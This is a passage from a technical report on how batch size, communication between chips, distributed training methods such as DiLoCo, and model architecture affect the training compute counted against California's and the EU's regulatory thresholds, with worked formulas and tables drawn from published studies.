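The standard account of this trade-off comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. McCandlish was then at OpenAI. Suppose an update moves the parameters by ε times the estimated gradient. To a good approximation, the expected fall in the loss is

fall = ε × g − ½ × ε² × (a + n / B)

Here g measures how steep the loss is, and a measures how sharply it curves, which matters because too long a step overshoots. The noise term n measures how much the gradients of single examples disagree. It is divided by the batch size B because averaging B examples cuts the variance by a factor of B. The best choice of ε is g / (a + n / B), and putting that back into the formula gives

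fall = (g² / 2a) / (1 + B_noise / B), with B_noise = n / a

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. When the batch equals it, an update achieves half of what a noise-free update would. In general, it takes 1 + B_noise / B real updates to match one noise-free update, and since each real update uses B examples, that makes B + B_noise examples. Adding this up over a whole training run gives two formulas:

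steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps the model would need with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with a tiny one. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min. In theory it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over training, but researchers find it by fitting the curve to real runs. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

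Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the second formula applies directly to the count in the law. Take a model that needs at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Batch size ÷ critical size | Steps ÷ minimum steps | Training compute (FLOP) | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6.25 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 75% |
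| 10 | 1.1 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 91% |

The finished model is equally good in every row. Training at a quarter of the critical batch size uses well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while training at three times the critical size uses double the threshold. Moving from the smaller batch to the larger takes 12 times as many chips but makes training only 3.75 times faster, even if no chip is ever idle. The choice between these batch sizes could put any model with a minimum training compute between 2.5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations on either side of the threshold.

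Developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on. If the batch is then too large, training takes the same number of operations but produces a weaker model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker Cerebras, reports results for a model with 610 million parameters trained on about 12 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The loss was 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch and 2.891 with 8,064, even after the training settings were retuned. This increase in loss means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token fell from 7.7% to 5.6%.

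### How widely the limit varies

The derivation covers only the next training step and assumes a simple training method with a well-chosen step length. McCandlish and colleagues call some of its assumptions "unfounded", but found that the resulting curve fitted most of their runs very well. The critical batch size ranged from about 40 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to about 3 million frames, for a program that plays the video game Dota 2 one-on-one.

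The largest useful batch size grows during training. For an older kind of language model, it rose from about 700 tokens at the start to about 100,000 later. As the model improves, the average gradient shrinks while the gradients of individual examples vary about as much as before, so more examples must be averaged to find the right direction. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a summary for general readers, forecast that harder tasks would make ever larger batches useful, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

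A team at Google had published a much larger set of experiments a month earlier in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018). They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. For each batch size, they retuned the learning rate (which sets the length of each step) and other settings, then counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error.

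Every workload tested followed the same pattern. Doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps at first, then saved fewer, and eventually saved none. The batch sizes at which this happened varied enormously between workloads. On the same images, the ResNet-50 network benefited from much larger batches than VGG-11 did. Transformers benefited from larger batches than an older design trained on the same text, and narrow transformers from larger batches than wide ones. Changing the data set made less difference, and a bigger data set did not consistently allow a bigger batch.

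An inspector who knew only a developer's batch size could not tell how much of the arithmetic was redundant, because that also depends on the training settings. Shallue and colleagues found that the popular rules for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size do not hold for every problem or batch size, so a developer who relies on one could waste more arithmetic than the formula predicts. They found no evidence that large batches inherently produce worse models. Large batches did better for a fixed number of steps because they covered more data. Small batches did better when the number of passes through the data, and therefore the number of operations, was fixed.

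### More data raises the limit, a bigger model hardly does

Developers have usually increased model size and training data together, so it is hard to tell which one allows larger batches. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated their effects using transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more data than ideal scaling would, which is a fifth of B_crit by McCandlish's formula.

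In experiments that increased model size and training data together, the critical batch size rose roughly with the square root of model size. When only the model grew and the target stayed at the performance reached with about 3 billion tokens of training, a tenfold larger model raised the critical batch size by only about 22%. When a model fixed at 302 million parameters was trained on more data, the critical batch size grew about as fast as when both increased.

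Bergsma and colleagues quote the resulting law as

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

where B is the batch size, in tokens, at which the 20% overhead appears, and D is the number of training tokens. Their own experiments, with a different data set and training method, gave nearly the same exponent. Ten times more data therefore allows a batch about three times larger.

The law also limits how far Gustafson's argument applies, that a bigger machine can do a bigger job in the same time. Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 3.5 times as much data, which raises the critical batch size by a factor of only 1.8. To finish in the same number of weeks, the developer needs ten times as many chips but has only 1.8 times as many examples to divide among them at each step. The chips then have to share the work on each example, so the speed of the network between them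 matters more.

A developer who wants to finish training sooner can instead train a smaller model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat models of 610 million trained on 20, in both time and operations. Many developers already train small models for longer than is compute-optimal under the scaling laws, because small models are cheaper to run, and these models should tolerate large batches well.

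Some evidence suggests that the limit does not grow steadily. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it at different points in the training of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At each point, they trained copies of the model with different batch sizes on 2 billion tokens each, and took the limit to be the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. The limit started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, for models of both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

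They also found that the gradient noise scale, which OpenAI said it used for GPT-3, underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. The simplified version that researchers normally measure assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, and the theory assumes a simpler training algorithm than the ones used for language models. The two formulas can still describe the trade-off well when B_crit is measured in real training runs.

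The branching method could also give regulators an estimate of redundant work without a second full training run. Each OLMo branch used about 0.3% of the tokens in a 600-billion-token run. A developer could run such a test from a few saved copies of the model, but the result depends on the assumption that losses that match after 2 billion tokens will continue to match.

### Better optimisers and growing batches

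The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. One with momentum carries over part of its previous updates, which smooths out noise. Shallue and colleagues found that momentum made no difference with small batches but let developers use much larger ones before the savings began to shrink. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that an optimiser called Schedule-Free deteriorated sharply at 2 million tokens per batch, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, did so at 4 million. Adding a form of momentum to Schedule-Free largely closed the gap.

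Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. According to *Muon* (2025), it needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and this advantage holds or grows as the batch gets bigger. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives a theory linking Muon's critical batch size to the variance of the gradients and the optimiser's settings. It is hard to say exactly how far Muon moves the limit because, as *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) notes, a plot of steps against batch size can have several bends, none of which is a true critical batch size.

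The token saving alone could bring a model below California's threshold. A model that needs 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with AdamW would need between 9.4 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25 with Muon. A better optimiser can reduce both the compute and the time needed to train a model of the same strength.

Because the useful batch size grows during training, developers can also start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same data in three ways. The run whose batch grew from 1,024 documents to 4,096 took 43% fewer steps than the run with a fixed batch of 1,024, and ended with a slightly lower loss (2.543 against 2.549). The run with a fixed batch of 4,096 took 75% fewer steps but ended with the highest loss, 2.551.

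A fixed large batch can be far more wasteful than that. An experiment in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) compared a run that used batches of 7.8 million tokens throughout with one that started at about 0.5 million and worked up to 7.8 million. The second run nearly matched the first run's loss with about a quarter of the tokens, so about three-quarters of the first run's operations were redundant. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), which tested models of up to 1 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens, found that it is best to switch to the large batch late in training. After the switch, the loss quickly falls to the level of a run that used the large batch from the start.

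One recent result seems to contradict the formula. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of training and reduce it only at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the constant phase in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, as expected, but larger batches needed less to reach lower losses. Training with batches below a certain size could not reach the target loss at all.

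The reversal is real for this training setup, which used one learning rate for every batch size, whereas McCandlish and Shallue tuned the rate for each. At a fixed learning rate, a small batch leaves a lot of noise in the parameters, and only a lower rate or a larger batch removes it. The untuned rate therefore probably caused part of the reversal. Even so, the smallest batch is not always the least wasteful, which makes E_min harder to determine than the formula implies.

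In reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task and learns from a reward, the limit is probably higher. A single reward at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which actions led to it, so the gradients are noisier. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes of 400 to 8,000 frames for simple Atari games and put the five-a-side version of Dota 2 at more than 8 million. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for Atari, but training didn't take many more steps, so most of the extra compute could run in parallel. These results come from game-playing programs in 2018, so they indicate only the direction of the difference for language models. Still, as a developer uses more of its training compute for reinforcement learning, pre-training results become a weaker guide to the amount of redundant work in the whole run.

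### How much of a frontier run is redundant

According to *Seesaw* (2025), large developers enlarge their batches during training and choose the schedule mostly by rule of thumb. *LIBRA* (2026) lists several schedules. Meta increased the batch size for Llama 3 from 4 million tokens to 16 million. DeepSeek-V3's batch size grew from 3,072 sequences to 15,360, or about 63 million tokens at 4,096 tokens a sequence. MiniMax-01's grew from 16 million tokens to 128 million.

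Converting Zhang's law to McCandlish's formula gives a rough estimate of the extra operations. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the 2022 scaling law, an efficient training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 50 trillion tokens.

| Largest batch (tokens) | Used for | Extra operations, 15 trillion training tokens | Extra operations, 50 trillion training tokens |
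|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | Llama 3 | 9% | 5% |
| 63 million | DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 20% |
| 128 million | MiniMax-01 | 72% | 41% |

These figures assume the largest batch throughout, so they overstate the overhead in runs that began with smaller ones. They also take a law that Zhang and colleagues fitted on at most about 25 billion tokens and apply it to 2,000 times as much data. If the critical batch size stops growing at around 17 million tokens, as it seemed to in OLMo, the overhead of the largest batches could be much higher than these figures suggest.

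Two experiments suggest that the law overestimates the extra data that larger batches need, at least for moderate batch sizes. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with any batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The law predicts that the largest batch would need about 30% more data than the smallest, but the losses differed by at most 0.004, equivalent to about 2% more data under the 2022 scaling law. For OLMo, the law predicts that a fixed batch of 4,096 documents would need 29% more data than one of 1,024, but the difference in loss was equivalent to only about 4% more data. These conversions are rough because they use constants from another laboratory's models, but both results are far below the predictions.

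Researchers also tend to leave a margin. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) took the batch size from Zhang's law, reduced it by 20% and rounded it down to a power of two. The aim was to compare models fairly, but a company that pays for its own chips has a similar reason to leave a margin.

Redundant examples therefore probably add between 5% and 25% to the pre-training count of a typical frontier model, and 10% is a reasonable single estimate. Full recomputation of activations adds more, at a third, and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would change the count far more. Under the 2022 scaling law, if 10% of the operations in a model's count are redundant, its reducible error is only about 1.5% higher than if all of them had been useful.

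A company that used a batch three times the critical size would be deliberately spending more to finish training sooner. For the model that needs at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, this batch would cost about $96 million more than one a quarter of the critical size, at Heim and Koessler's price, and would cut a 100-day run to 27 days. The largest AI companies could afford that, but they would also need 12 times as many chips, and a company with that many chips available would usually rather train a stronger model.

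Neither the European Commission nor California corrects for batch size, so computation spent on redundant examples counts in full. A developer just above the threshold can therefore legitimately get below it by using a smaller batch. If training a model with a batch of one-fifth of the critical size took 1.05 × 10^26 operations, the developer could reduce the count to 10^26 by using a batch of one-seventh of the critical size instead. The model would be just as capable, but training would take a third longer.

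## How communication between chips limits training

The critical batch size limits how many examples a developer can usefully divide among chips at each update. To use more chips than this limit allows, the developer must also divide the model among chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results many times per update. Waiting for those results makes training slower and more expensive, but does not add to the compute counted toward a legal threshold. If training is split between distant sites that rarely exchange results, the chips stay busy, but some of their work is redundant and still counts toward the threshold.

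### Four ways to split a training run

In data parallelism, the method that needs large batches, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients at every update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter at each update, or 200 billion for a model with 100 billion parameters. The chips can send the gradients for some layers while they are still computing others, which means that much of this communication adds no time to training. Averaging the gradients also takes arithmetic, but with 1,000 copies and 16 million tokens per update, it adds only about 0.001% to the number of operations in training.

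A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers often have each chip store a slice of the parameters and collect the rest just before it needs them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Nvidia, puts the resulting traffic between chips at 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism, and higher if the chips process each batch in several portions. The layers always run in the same order, so the chips can fetch parameters ahead of time.

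Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer. Each chip multiplies its own slice of the layer's numbers, and the chips then exchange and add up their partial results before the next layer can start. This exchange happens in every layer and can't begin until the calculation before it has finished, so it is hard to run at the same time as other calculations. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism among chips that share the fastest links, inside one server or rack.

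Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. A stage sends the next one only its output for each token, which is little data. But the last stage has nothing to do until the first examples reach it. If a whole batch went through 16 stages in one piece, 15 of them would be idle at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into portions and send them through one after another. With K stages and m portions,

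idle share = (K − 1) / (K − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, each stage is idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 portions and 19% if it is split into 64. Unless the batch grows, using more portions makes each one smaller, and a chip that works on small portions spends more of its time fetching parameters from its own memory. Developers can also give each chip several separate groups of layers. With four groups per chip, the idle share in the 64-portion example drops to 5.5%, but the chips have to exchange more data. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it needs about twice the memory. All these schedules perform the same arithmetic, so the choice between them doesn't affect the count of operations.

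Some models have layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to its experts and back. If too many tokens go to the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an imbalance below 1.2 times in 97.1% of updates, but as high as 2.6 times in the rest.

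Those rare spikes also filled the chips' memory and crashed the run. On 512 chips, a setting that left little memory spare gave 30.0% utilisation between crashes, while a safe setting, which recomputed all the activations, gave 24.6%. The lower figure mostly reflects repeated arithmetic rather than more waiting, because utilisation normally excludes recomputation. With recomputation included, the chips ran at nearly 33% of peak under the safe setting.

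### Measured utilisation

Published figures vary a lot, and the number of chips only partly explains why. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, while *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a best of 31% on up to 512 chips. Zhai and colleagues reached 35% on 12,288 chips with a 1.04-trillion-parameter model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training, or 18% including slow restarts.

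Some of the variation in utilisation comes from the choice of peak speed. Fan and colleagues trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 1.06 × 10^15 per chip. That is a little under half of the 16-bit peak that the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses for the closely related B300, but about a quarter of the 8-bit peak. An estimate of training compute based on the hardware can therefore be wrong by a factor of two if it combines the peak for one number format with the utilisation for another.

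Adding chips to a job of fixed size lowers utilisation quickly. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports that utilisation fell from 40% to under 15% when the number of chips rose from 16 to 256 and the batch stayed at 32 examples. Training was therefore less than six times faster with 16 times as many chips.

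Efficiency falls less if the batch grows with the number of chips. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Fernandez and colleagues found that throughput per chip fell by 37% between 128 chips and 2,048. That is a small model for so many chips, and newer software is more efficient. Fan and colleagues kept 98% of the speed per chip when they tripled the number of chips from 4,096 to 12,288. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports about 90% efficiency on the Aurora supercomputer from 1,538 to 12,288 processor tiles. Results were similar when every expert received the same number of tokens, so uneven routing did not cause the 10% loss.

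These percentages measure only how fast the chips work. A test that triples the batch size along with the number of chips can show 98% efficiency even if the extra examples improve the model very little. Past the critical batch size, a developer who enlarges the batch to keep chips from waiting replaces idle time, which doesn't count toward the legal threshold, with computation that does count but adds little to what the model learns.

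Failures cause serious delays on the largest machines, because ordinary training needs every chip to work at once and one broken chip stops them all. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta report that a regular job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time training. With 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Their method raises this to 80% by restarting only the copy of the model that contains the broken chip while the other copies keep training. If utilisation is 40% while the chips are training, the whole run uses 18% of capacity with ordinary restarts and 32% with their method. After an ordinary restart, the chips must also repeat any updates made since the model was last saved. These repeated updates are the only part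 of a failure that adds to the number of operations.

Later stages of training can use even less of a chip's capacity. *EngGPT2* reports 3.6 × 10^20 operations in 4,000 chip-hours of post-training, or about 2.5 × 10^13 per chip per second. The chips in *Deep Ignorance* averaged 22 times that speed. Post-training involves generating text one token at a time and stopping often to synchronise or run tests, so chip-hours become less reliable for estimating operations as developers do more post-training.

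Power records don't solve the inspector's problem either, because a chip that spends much of its time waiting draws almost as much electricity as one that is computing. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, throughput per chip fell by 37%, but power per chip fell by only about 6%, from 658 watts to 620.

Even the developer's own software can miscount operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an error in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, that overstated the operations of a mixture-of-experts model about threefold because the formula assumed larger experts than the model had. For another design, the program reported 24.5% utilisation when counters on the chips showed 15.6%. After a correction, the two methods agreed to within 3–4%. A developer who trusted a threefold error would report 1.5 × 10^26 operations for a run that took 5 × 10^25,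 which is a larger distortion than the waiting described above could cause in an honest count.

### How large a three-month run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can be if it has to finish in three months. A larger run needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. The most efficient piece is shaped like a cube, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and network traffic proportional to its surface area. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, each chip eventually finishes its arithmetic before the network can deliver the next data.

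By one estimate, communication between chips starts to limit the training of a dense model on H100s at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At that size, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Larger runs are possible, but they waste more of the hardware's capacity.

Latency, the minimum delay before any result arrives, sets a harder limit. They assume a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in each direction, so every update involves 400 multiplications that have to follow one another, and each takes at least 9 microseconds including the network delay. The limit follows in five steps:

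1. One update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leave room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens per update, the model can read 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for 4.3 × 10^14 parameters.
5. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D then gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Buying more chips can't raise this number, because the 400 multiplications are the serial part in Amdahl's law. The limit does depend heavily on the assumptions, since it grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the number of layers. The point at which utilisation starts to fall is just as sensitive:

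| Assumption, for a dense three-month run on H100 chips | Utilisation starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| All chips joined at the speed of links inside a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Useful batch grows with compute^0.33 instead of compute^0.17 | 3 × 10^33 |

The baseline also leaves out chip failures and recomputation and assumes perfectly balanced experts, all of which make it optimistic.

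Faster chips alone don't raise the limit. It was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10^28, than for the H100, because arithmetic speed increased more than network speed between the two. Larger groups of closely linked chips help more. The baseline joins eight H100s at full speed, whereas a rack of GB300s joins 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that fast links between servers, which were already on sale in 2024, could raise the limit to about 10^30, where latency becomes the main constraint. The limit for current hardware is probably between 2 × 10^28 and 10^30.

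Nobody has tested this directly. The GB300 run by Fan and colleagues is large by published standards, but three months of training at its speed would use almost exactly 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. Reaching 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time would take about 2.4 million GB300s.

Research on batch sizes may matter more to these limits than hardware. Llama 3's largest batch was 16 million tokens, four times the size assumed here. If a batch that large were useful, both limits would rise 16-fold. Zhang's law implies that when data and model size grow together, the useful batch grows roughly as compute^0.24, which is about halfway between the two rates in the table.

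The largest training runs now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, and at fourfold growth a year they would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a little over two years. Communication between chips may then make further growth more expensive, but it won't prevent a company with enough chips from reaching the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### Training across distant sites

A company whose chips are spread over several sites has much slower links between them. Even in nearby buildings, Salpekar and colleagues measured delays 30 times longer between buildings than within a rack. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, gets round slow links by exchanging results much less often. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

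1. Every site starts with the same model, called a replica.
2. Each site trains its replica on its own data for a set number of updates, 30 in most of their tests, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved from its starting value.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model, with momentum from earlier rounds.
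6. Every site replaces its replica with the new shared model and starts again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, an average decrease of 0.08. If the second optimiser has a learning rate of 0.8, then, ignoring momentum, it lowers the shared value by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, to 0.936.

In simulations with a 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary data parallelism between sites needed a bandwidth of about 127 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time. Exchanging results only every 100 updates reduced this to 2 gigabits a second.

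Between exchanges, though, the replicas drift apart. Each learns from only part of the data, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Charles and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same number of tokens with each method. Here is how DiLoCo's final loss compared with that of ordinary training:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
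| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Charles and colleagues also fitted a power law to ordinary training. It implies that an ordinary run could have matched the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas using about 20% fewer operations, and the one trained with four replicas using about 5% fewer.

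Even that understates the compute lost by splitting up training, because a single replica using the second optimiser also beat ordinary training at every model size. Compared with that single replica, about 26% of the operations were redundant with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, and about 5% with two. If the 26% held at the scale of the American threshold, eight sites would need 10^26 FLOP to train a model that a single site could train with 7.4 × 10^25.

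The penalty for using eight replicas shrank steadily as models grew, so it probably wouldn't stay the same at larger scales. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to ordinary training. With four replicas, however, the penalty stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters, possibly because they predicted the settings for the larger models instead of tuning them.

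DiLoCo could also loosen the limits on very large runs by allowing larger batches. In ordinary training, the best batch size grew roughly as compute^0.14, a little slower than in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline. With DiLoCo, it grew as compute^0.23, and using eight replicas instead of one doubled the best batch size. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, doubling the batch size would raise the limits fourfold.

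Distributed runs were larger in 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving freely. It was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but those models also differed in data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much distributed training affected performance. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

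Google's newer version lets the sites run at different speeds. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, without waiting for slow or broken sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare it with ordinary training. A model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens scored 69.8 on text tests with eight sites and 70.1 with ordinary training, a difference small enough to be noise. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than ordinary training after 26 billion tokens but slightly better after 260 billion. Going from eight sites to 16 lowered its average score on image tests from 37.6 to 33.6 but hardly changed its text score.

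That 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the EU's threshold. Expecting the penalty to stay this small at 10^26 FLOP is an extrapolation, although the trend with more data is favourable.

Chips that spend less time waiting can end up doing more redundant work, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a small model at eight simulated sites with a mix of faster and slower chips. When the central program waited for all eight sites before merging, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it merged as soon as any site reported, no chip waited, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 for the same number of tokens. When it paused briefly to let more sites report, the score rose to 37.0 and every chip still stayed busy.

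Avoiding waits would help most on machines bigger than any in use today. Douillard and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Training split across eight separate sites did useful work 88% of the time, so it would perform about 50% more operations in the same number of weeks. A developer using separate sites would cross a compute threshold sooner and would also end up with a stronger model, unless drift wasted more than a third of the work.

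## How architecture and algorithms change what an operation buys

Faster networks and better scheduling let a developer train the same model with less time spent waiting by the chips. Changing the model's design changes how much it learns from each operation, so two training runs that use the same number of operations can produce models of very different strength. Developers adopted today's standard design, the transformer, partly because it keeps parallel chips busy, but it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token.

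### Training on every position at once

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary after each. Each summary depends on the previous one, so training on a text of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 sequential steps, however many chips the developer has.

Each layer of a transformer uses an operation called attention to access all the earlier tokens directly, rather than relying on a running summary of them. The whole text is available during training, so the model can compute its predictions for all 4,000 positions at the same time. Only its layers, perhaps 100 of them, must run in sequence. With a batch of 1,000 such texts, a transformer layer can process 4 million tokens at once, while a recurrent layer can process 1,000.

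Transformers reduce idle loss, and they also learn more per operation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as many to reach a lower one. A likely reason is that a recurrent network such as an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. In a 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

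### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

In a list of 10,000 true-or-false variables, each one after the first could be calculated from earlier ones. For example, the first might be true, the second the opposite of the first, and the third true if the first two agree. A person with a pencil can work out the last variable in 10,000 easy steps, but a transformer that has to answer immediately has only about as many steps as it has layers.

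A wider model can work on more lines within the same layer, but it can't finish a line whose inputs it hasn't calculated yet. It could skip ahead by preparing an answer for every combination of the missing inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional input. Some lists have shortcuts. For example, if every line reverses the one before, the model only has to count the lines. Computer scientists think no shortcut works for all lists.

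William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit with a constant number of layers can reproduce a limited-precision transformer's single pass over a text of any length. Most computer scientists believe that some problems solvable in reasonable time need more than a tiny amount of working memory. If so, no such transformer can solve those problems for every input in one pass. Under a related assumption, extra width doesn't help either unless it grows exponentially. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer would have similar limits.

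*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuxi Liu, Konpat Preechakul and colleagues, argues that many useful problems are of this serial kind, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decisions that depend on earlier decisions. If so, more parallel computation couldn't replace more sequential steps. The theorem makes this plausible but doesn't show how much it matters in practice. It concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the length at which a 100-layer model starts to fail. A model that finds a good approximation may also never need the exact method.

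Models can also get around the limit by writing out their reasoning. Each token the model writes becomes an input to its next pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning from a 100-layer model allow up to 100,000 sequential steps. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that can write enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. The finished model does this work while answering, so it doesn't count toward training compute.

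The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D does not account for depth. A transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so a model with 100 layers of width 10,000 has 120 billion parameters, as does one with 25 layers of width 20,000. Training them on the same text takes the same number of operations under the formula, but the 100-layer model can do four times as many steps in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula implies that the 25-layer model could use 16 times as much compute before network delays stopped a three-month run from growing. Kaplan's group found in 2020 that a model's shape hardly affects its loss over a wide range, so the difference would show up mainly in serial problems that the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

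### Sparse experts

A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, processes each token with only a few of its experts. A developer therefore has to distinguish the model's total parameters from its active parameters, the only ones used in the arithmetic for a given token.

Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes an open project's model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. At 6 × 16 billion operations per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 1.04 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the choice between the two counts matters even more:

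| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | Count from active parameters | Count from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 1.04 trillion | 16 billion | 129 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

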